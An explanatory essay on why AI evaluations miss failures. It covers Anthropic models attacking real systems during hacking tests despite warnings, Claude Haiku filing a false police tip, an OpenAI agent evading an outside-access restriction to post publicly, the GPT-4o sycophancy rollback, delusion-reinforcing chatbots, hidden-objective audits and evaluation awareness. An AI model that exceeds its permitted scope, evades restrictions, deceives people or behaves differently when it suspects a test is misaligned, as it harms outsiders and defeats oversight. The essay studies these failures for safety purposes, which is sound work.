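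Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But its pre-release audits had also not revealed that a model might act this way. The failure was *unimagined* in the sense that Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, which was one faint warning, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

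### Does changing the belief change the behaviour?

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Researchers tested the explanation by cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, editing the evidence in it, and having the model continue from there many times. When a continuation ran for several steps, another model simulated the outside world's responses.

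Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. When the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

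Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission, but not to further evidence that the company was real. It had already written that the company was real, and when a registration record showed that the business was years old, the share of continuations in which it accessed the company's systems stayed at about two-thirds. That share fell to 23 percent with a banner forbidding access and to zero with a note from the operator.

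The internal research model had stopped attacking when it came across a real company's name, but in only 5.5 percent of replays did it stop within ten steps. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

For Mythos 5, then, *t* and *u* were close, at least while the evidence was only hints. A simulated test could have been a reasonable guide to its conduct even if the model had recognised the simulation. This supports Järviniemi and colleagues' advice to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes that nothing is real. But the replays were themselves simulations, and some began after the model had already acted badly, which may have encouraged it to continue.

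Asking Mythos 5 about its conduct would have been a much worse test than observing what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the person it was attacking was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

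Anthropic found signs that the model's own activity biased how it interpreted the evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the PyPI run in isolation, judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's output clearly stated this at about 1 percent of steps. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped the model 90 percent of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40 percent when given three turns earlier. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a rule given only at the start may have had little effect by the end.

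Training may contribute to the bias. Many of Anthropic's training exercises take place in simulated settings, where a model that assumes it is in a simulation is usually right. The company suggests that its models may have learned to make that assumption whenever they are uncertain.

### A false tip to the police

Some tests reach the real world by design. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on live websites, including some US government sites. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

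In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

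The mistaken assumption here was that a list of forbidden actions would cover every harmful action. Whoever wrote the list faced Schelling's problem of having to list things that had not occurred to them.

The failure then went unnoticed for weeks. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which lasted 81 days, "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

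Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. An imitation of the internet contains mistakes that a capable model can notice, so a safer test may be easier to recognise. The navy made a similar trade-off when it replaced live warheads with water-filled ones. Replaying real conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but it does not give an agent a safe internet to act on.

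### Audits with a planted flaw

Testers cannot easily count the failures they miss in an ordinary model, but they can give a model a known flaw and see whether auditors find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these errors and hide that it was doing so. It then exploited others that were described in the documents but not covered by the further training, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

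Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

Access probably made the difference, but the second group had only one team, so skill or luck could also explain the failure. Three successes in three attempts are also weak evidence of reliability. By the same reasoning as the three-over-*n* bound, the true success rate could be as low as 37 percent, since three successes in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time at that rate (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

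The planted flaw may also have been easier to find than a natural one. The training data contained documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit, and the teams were playing a game built around a concealed problem, so they had good reason to keep looking. Anthropic later searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, so finding a planted flaw is weak evidence that a team would find one nobody has imagined.

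A planted flaw can still show whether a test can detect anything. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack. Either the models were safe or the simulation could not have provoked an attack from any model. Anthropic therefore also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat for higher scores, and this version attacked in 38 percent of runs. The simulation could therefore detect at least that flaw, but Mythos 5, one of the eight models that passed, took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag test.

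## Which failures appear only after people start using a system?

Some failures take days or weeks of use to develop, so a test that ends after one reply will miss them even if the model cannot tell that it is being tested. Others appear at once, but evaluators mistake them for success. OpenAI met both problems in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

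### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such a model. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

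The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and incorporated newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The combined model then went through review, where its results on prepared tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. The few users who got the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers on the staff talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. No test in the review measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

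OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over its testers' impressions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night staff changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

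*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Both accounts can be true only if the discussion never became a formal finding.

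OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the version the company restored was also too flattering. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it is poorly suited to catching a fault that grows a little with every update.

### Was it a blind spot or an ignored warning?

AI developers already knew that sycophancy was a risk. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI seems to have underestimated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It wrote afterwards that many more were doing so than a year earlier.

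When OpenAI tested the changes separately, the flattery was *unrepresented*, because it came from their combination. It was also unrepresented in the prepared tests, since none of them measured it. The A/B test was more misleading, because flattery probably raised the new version's score, whereas a practice torpedo that ran too deep had looked no better than a good one. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of this version were also more likely to come back daily, which the company tracked as a measure of success.

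Users noticed the failure within two days, so it was common and hardly counts as *untriggered*. More runs of the same tests would not have helped.

OpenAI launched the update despite the expert testers' warning, largely because of how the review was designed. A failed safety test could stop a launch but an odd tone could not, and testers with misgivings had no score to set against the A/B result. Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was. Launching over the testers' doubts was a reasonable bet that went wrong if they feel uneasy about every second update, but careless if they rarely do. OpenAI has not published how often they feel uneasy, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that the company has not disclosed which benchmarks decide a release either.

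The lack of a sycophancy test was probably the larger fault, because a test would have measured what was only a vague impression. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch. Three months after the withdrawal, Georgetown Law found no independent way to check whether OpenAI had made the promised changes.

### What a short test leaves out

A sycophancy test that scores single replies would still miss failures that build up over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

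*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. A range of models wrote the next reply to excerpts of up to 20 messages from these conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The comparison is imperfect because only the longer conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, and the AI model that scored the replies was right about 78 percent of the time. A separate analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly in the same conversation still found that 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points.

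A failure can appear within a few messages. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply met the study's requirements but a later reply broke one of them.

Memory can carry sycophancy from one conversation to the next. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how readily several models sided with someone asking for personal advice. When the researchers supplied a profile of the user drawn from those two weeks, this measure of sycophancy rose by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Testers who always start with an empty memory would have missed the increases.

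Emotional reliance takes even longer to appear, and companies cannot tell it from loyalty by looking at usage figures. In a four-week randomised study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants were significantly more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, but unhappy people may use chatbots more.

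Users also change, and the model then responds to the changed user. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how well earlier messages predicted later ones. A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies that faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

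The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply (an increase of 1.09 in log-odds). These are statistical links, and something outside the chat, such as lack of sleep, could drive both sides. An experiment would settle the question, but one that encouraged delusions would be unethical.

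Finally, several systems and organisations can interact in ways that no single test includes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that took on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The contest's instructions were to post results publicly, and the model did so after getting around a restriction on outside access. The method it posted was harmless, and OpenAI quickly closed the post, but six later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating at the time.

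Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users make stronger claims than any of this research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The timing doesn't establish what caused the crises. OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death suits at the time of their report. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reports that a court had grouped a number of mental health cases into one California proceeding, and asks readers to reserve judgement. The claims that ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths were still allegations at that point.

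### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for everyday failures before release. The method starts with recent real conversations, stripped of identifying details. A program picks one of the user's messages, deletes everything after it, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated auditors search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other programs count known kinds. After the release, OpenAI takes the same measurements on real traffic and compares them with the forecast from the simulated replies.

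The company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially, the replay correctly forecast the direction 92 percent of the time. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

The replays also gave models few clues that they were in a test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, and the model labelled 5.1 percent of replays as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic and nearly all conventional evaluations. Replays therefore avoid much of the distortion that evaluation awareness causes.

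According to the full paper by Williams and colleagues, the 92 percent is 12 correct forecasts out of 13, nine of which concerned releases that had already happened. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13 cases. The 13 are the cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, the replay was right in 20, or 74 percent, and the difficult prompts in 16. The 74 percent is a better guide to how far to trust a single forecast, because a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much.

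For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results. They compared the forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same. The replay did better than this assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and had no advantage overall. Eleven kinds changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay did better on eight of those. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

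Some of the errors were large. *Calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance occurred 32.1 times per 100,000, against a forecast of 10.6. The previous model's rate of 12.6 would have been a slightly better guess. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real ChatGPT, rather than to users growing attached over time. They estimated that if the replay had imitated ChatGPT perfectly, no error would have been larger than about 2.5 times.

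Calculator hacking was also the only new behaviour that the method caught. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it in a replay of that release. But OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it ran this audit. There was also only one attempt, and even an audit that catches just one new behaviour in 20 could succeed in a single attempt.

Replaying ordinary messages through the GPT-4o update would probably have produced plenty of flattering replies, which OpenAI's prepared tests did not. But the replay could have stopped the update only if somebody had counted flattery as a failure. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked include reinforcing delusions and encouraging reliance, but not sycophancy as such.

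### What old conversations cannot show

A replay is still a finite sample, so the three-over-*n* bound applies. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations.

Old conversations also underrepresent new uses. If people begin asking for personal advice, or a new tool lets them give the system access to their email, earlier messages will include too few examples of either. Williams and colleagues roughly measured how much stale data matters. When they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The replays also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use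 their data.

Long tasks are harder to replay because the files and websites the agent used have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 sessions from its own employees' coding work. When that model had access to the original files and records, its imitation was realistic enough that a model trying to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

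This result is promising for ordinary coding work. But earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, so replaying their sessions would seldom put a new model in the situations that a more persistent model reaches after hours of trying.

The replay also ends after one reply, which the user never reads, so it cannot show how the reply affects what the user says next. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts in early experiments. That is some reassurance about average rates, but less about slow changes in a user. If each conversation with a new model made a person 1 percent more dependent on it, nobody could detect the change in one reply, but after 100 conversations the person would be 2.7 times as dependent (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7).

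*DelusionEval* has the same limit, and it may also understate the harm because its replays lacked ChatGPT's memory and other features of the real product. When Moore and colleagues replayed the conversations, GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for the chatbots in the original transcripts. They expected some drop because they had picked conversations that went badly.

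### Learning from use, and who pays for it

Releasing a system in stages can limit the damage from failures that appear only in use. Suppose a failure seriously harms one user in 100,000. A first stage of 300,000 users would include three cases on average, and has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Releasing to 500 million people at once would harm about 5,000. Staged release prevents most of this harm only if someone recognises the first few cases as failures of the system.

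OpenAI's long-running model is a good example of a stage that worked. The company first gave the model to a limited number of employees and monitored what it did. OpenAI found failures that its existing evaluations had missed, including the public contest post, and paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and added a monitor that watches a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

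The GPT-4o update also had a staged release, since an A/B test is a small release. The problem got through because OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, and they did. A stage must also last long enough for the failure to develop. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates, about one every ten weeks. A four-week study of emotional reliance would take up much of that interval, and harm that takes six months to develop would not appear before the next version replaced the one under study.

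Incident reports can reveal harms that develop slowly, if someone collects them. In March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

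User reports underrepresent harms that users don't recognize. People complained quickly about absurd flattery, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a false belief has no reason to complain. Much of the evidence on delusions exists because former users, many of them from a support group, later donated their chat logs. User reports also can't show how common a harm is. To estimate this, OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. That figure includes people who would have shown those signs without a chatbot, but doesn't count them separately.

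OpenAI learned from these failures. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, delusional replies fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o to 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's own tests, the accompanying changes improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. People kept using the earlier versions during the 14 months between the first emails and that improvement.

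Those people had not agreed to take part in an experiment. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had little reason to distrust a chatbot that had suddenly become more flattering. The company has since proposed an opt-in early testing phase. This is fairer, but the volunteers may be quite unlike the people most at risk, so the test could miss the same harm again.

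## What do scenario exercises leave out?

Governments and companies use scenario exercises to rehearse pandemics and AI disasters because nobody gets hurt, the technology need not exist yet, and the script can skip ahead to harms that take months to develop. But participants can respond only to what is in the script, and its writers leave a great deal out.

### How organisers build a scenario exercise

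RAND runs exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025.

RAND sponsored the exercise itself, using its income and donations, to find out what information, abilities and plans the US government would want in an AI crisis. In the script, a cyberattack hits robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Ten to 16 players act as the president's senior security advisers. A timed event then moves the scenario forward a week, and the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control launched the attack and are spreading worldwide. The session ends after two hours, and RAND's analysts use the notes to write a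 report.

The format needs no preparation from players, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. But each of these choices also rules something out.

Exercise sponsors seldom ask whether they might cause the crisis themselves. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had funded an AI developer. In the scenario, criminals used the developer's model for cyberattacks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed. Outsiders designed the exercise (RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila), which probably made this premise easier to include.

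A script also needs an event that brings the players together. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario in RAND's series presents an acute crisis. This suits a cyberattack but not a gradual harm, such as a 1 percent rise in chatbot users' dependence, which would not prompt a meeting of the National Security Council. Several crises at once are also hard to fit into two hours, yet RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Officials would then face each new incident with staff and money already committed to the last one, whereas players start without such commitments.

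Scenario exercises leave out political will because players face no consequences for their decisions. In "Robot Insurgency", players recommend a course of action to a president whom nobody plays, and no voter or company can punish them for it. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The organisers also write the timed event before play begins, so the players' decisions in the first hour cannot prevent it. The exercise can show what the players would try, but not whether it would work.

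RAND asks players which capabilities they wanted, so its reports list them. After a scenario about an AI-related biological crisis, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) listed better disease surveillance, more intelligence work and monitoring of how the technology spreads. These are sensible ideas, but to test one, RAND would have to run the scenario again with the new capability in place and let it change the outcome.

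### What the UK rehearsed before Covid-19

Covid-19 provides a rare chance to compare exercises with a real crisis. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK's Covid-19 public inquiry, Hallett (2024) examined the exercises held before the pandemic.

The largest recent exercise, Cygnus, lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people. They acted out four meetings of COBR, the UK government's crisis centre, during a fictional influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

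The Cygnus script began in the seventh week of the pandemic. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows almost 5,000-fold in seven weeks, so tracing each infected person's contacts may be possible at the start but hopeless by then. Participants practised coping with a virus that had already spread, and Hallett found that the exercise gave them no chance to test whether they could stop or suppress it early.

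Exercise Alice, eight months earlier, did deal with containment on a small scale. In its scenario, three hospital patients had MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, and the outbreak grew to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It carried out some at least partly, but not the briefing or the work on quarantine.

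Cygnus also produced a clear warning that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody mentioned this conclusion when a committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic flu in February 2017. The committee asked for work on three other matters, including whether non-essential workers should stay at home. A new board took on the follow-up but left all three out of its plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

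Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. An exercise that leads to a committee can therefore reassure a minister without making the country safer. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations were still incomplete in Scotland when Covid-19 arrived.

The misses were of different kinds:

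| Problem in 2020 | What earlier exercises had done | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory national lockdown | None had tested one | Unimagined |
| Mass testing and contact tracing | Alice covered 50 cases, and none covered a pandemic of a new disease | Unrepresented |
| Plans for quarantine | Alice asked for them, but the department did not complete them | Unheeded |
| Too little spare capacity in hospitals and social care | Cygnus identified the shortage | Unheeded |

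Officials had come close to imagining the stay-at-home order of March 2020, which Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable". The committee had asked about a voluntary version three years earlier, but officials then dropped the idea.

Hallett wrote with the advantage of hindsight, but the 12 unassigned actions and the long gaps between meetings are matters of record.

Better exercises might not have changed much. South Korea, which Hallett holds up as a model, expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after a real outbreak of MERS. A real outbreak may persuade governments to spend money when a simulated one cannot. But experience can also mislead. Hallett concludes that the mild flu pandemic of 2009–10 gave British governments a false sense of security.

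### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a similar exercise in August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, described in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), tourists returning from China spread a new influenza virus around the world. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

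The planners chose a disease that was easier to fight than Covid-19, though their exercise now seems to have predicted the pandemic. In the scenario, existing antiviral drugs worked against the virus, and a stockpiled vaccine could serve as a first dose. Doctors had neither at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

Several of the exercise's findings held up. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for help. It would need more than $10 billion immediately and would have to ask Congress for it. American factories could not produce enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same supplies. The exercise could not show how quickly Congress would provide the money, which depended on politics.

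According to HuffPost, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The criticism is fair for the confusion over legal powers, which officials could have begun to clear up within weeks. It is less fair for the factories, because HHS dated its final report January 2020, the month the country confirmed its first Covid-19 case.

The exercise paid less attention to the weaknesses of its sponsor, HHS. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed it, also summarised its findings. He began with gaps in legal powers, funding and manufacturing, none of which HHS could close alone. The body of the report is more critical and notes, for example, that parts of HHS gave healthcare companies inconsistent and inaccurate guidance. But because play began on day 47, the exercise never tested how HHS would handle the first weeks. In February 2020 HHS's Centers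 for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a faulty Covid-19 test, which held up American testing for weeks.

### What the AI exercises assume

Intelligence Rising, one of the older AI exercises, began in 2018 as a free-form discussion and became a tabletop game with firmer rules in 2019. Players represent governments, such as China's, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. A rival can therefore spoil a player's plan, which cannot happen in "Robot Insurgency".

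The game's three lead facilitators drew lessons from almost four years of play, up to July 2024, through structured questioning by an outside party. They had seen far more games than any player, but they also ran the games they were judging, so their conclusions reflect the rules as well as the players. The roles can also become outdated quickly. For example, the original cast could not have included Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

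RAND has the largest series of scenario exercises. Girven, one of its researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

"Robot Insurgency" mainly found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. No government could easily do both, so players wanted a fast way to identify the attacker. They also listed steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

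The European officials, by contrast, spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. In the second half of the exercise, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, and the officials lost the influence they had over a single company.

Other exercises have brought in people closer to the decisions. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day session that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, partly because these are becoming more plausible. A day's discussion can show whether a scenario is coherent, but it provides little evidence of how likely the scenario is. In July 2026, members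 of the US Congress, who at least know what their colleagues would vote for, discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

AI companies also hold exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack on banks, internet connections, power or water. The possible causes include an AI escaping from a company's own tests, so these companies do consider their own failures. But the planning is mainly about educating Congress and shaping the laws that would follow, so a company could do very well in such an exercise without getting better at preventing the catastrophe.

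### How the assumptions compare with events

"Robot Insurgency" was set 12 to 18 months ahead, and that time has passed without any such attack. RAND was not making a forecast, so this doesn't count against the exercise.

RAND told players to assume that technology and world politics would be much the same except where the script specified a change, an instruction that is now outdated. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, models improve in 12 to 18 months by two to three times as much as DeepSeek's did from V3 to R1. The script gave the attacker new abilities but not the defenders. Curi writes that most cybersecurity professionals now see AI as the only answer to rogue AI.

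Events have supported the European finding about dependence on developers. Anthropic itself found and disclosed both its models' break-ins at real companies and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In cases like these, requiring developers to report what they find is the quickest way to identify the attacker.

A reporting rule would help less with a model that criminals can download and run themselves. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and who asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. The theft resembles the second half of the European script, but it is one case and fell far short of a national crisis.

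It is too early to judge the companies' assumptions, including their planners' expectation that Congress would act quickly after a catastrophe. Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, so their forecast runs until October 2027. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

### Letting the opponent choose

The Naval War College's games avoided some of these limits because a person played the enemy and tried to make the other side's plan fail. In a Hoover Institution webinar on the games, Friedman contrasted them with British and, he suspected, Japanese games, in which officers acted out their own plan and then asked what could go wrong.

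The players in "Robot Insurgency" wanted to know the rogue AI's aims, but it did not communicate, and nobody was playing it. RAND could give that role to a person and let them choose the AI's aims in secret. The other players would then have to work out those aims from the AI's behaviour, and their decisions would affect what it did next. As Schelling argued, an opponent can also make moves that would never occur to the planners.

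A person playing an AI will still reason like a person, much as the college's Orange players reasoned like American officers. An opponent who is free to choose their own moves can also ruin an expensive exercise on the first morning, and umpires may then restore the sunken ships, as they did in Millennium Challenge.

### Hanley's tree of repeated games

Even an opponent who is free to choose follows only one course in each game. Hanley notes that most US defence games last between a day and a week and explore essentially one course of action, which depends on the scenario and on who happens to attend. He proposes playing the same crisis many times and recording every game on a single tree diagram.

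Each branch point in the tree is a decision. A solid line marks the move a player made, and dashed lines mark the options the player considered and rejected. The next game can then follow a dashed line. Hanley tried this with the Naval War College's Halsey games, a series that began in 2003. Red, the opponent, considered three opening moves in game 15 and chose one, then opened game 16 with one of the two it had rejected.

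Nine of the games covered the same contingency. Red followed one broad strategy in games 10 to 14, another in games 15 to 17, and a third in game 19. Blue, the American side, knew Red's strategy but not its detailed plans. Smaller changes of plan did not affect who did better overall, but changes of strategy did. Blue's best response differed for each of Red's three strategies, so a staff that had played only the first five games could have gone to war with the wrong plan.

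The tree could also have helped the British planners. Alice covered a small coronavirus outbreak, and Cygnus covered a vast influenza outbreak. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency combined the two and asked how the country might slow or stop a new disease on a pandemic scale. A shared diagram would have shown that combination as an empty branch.

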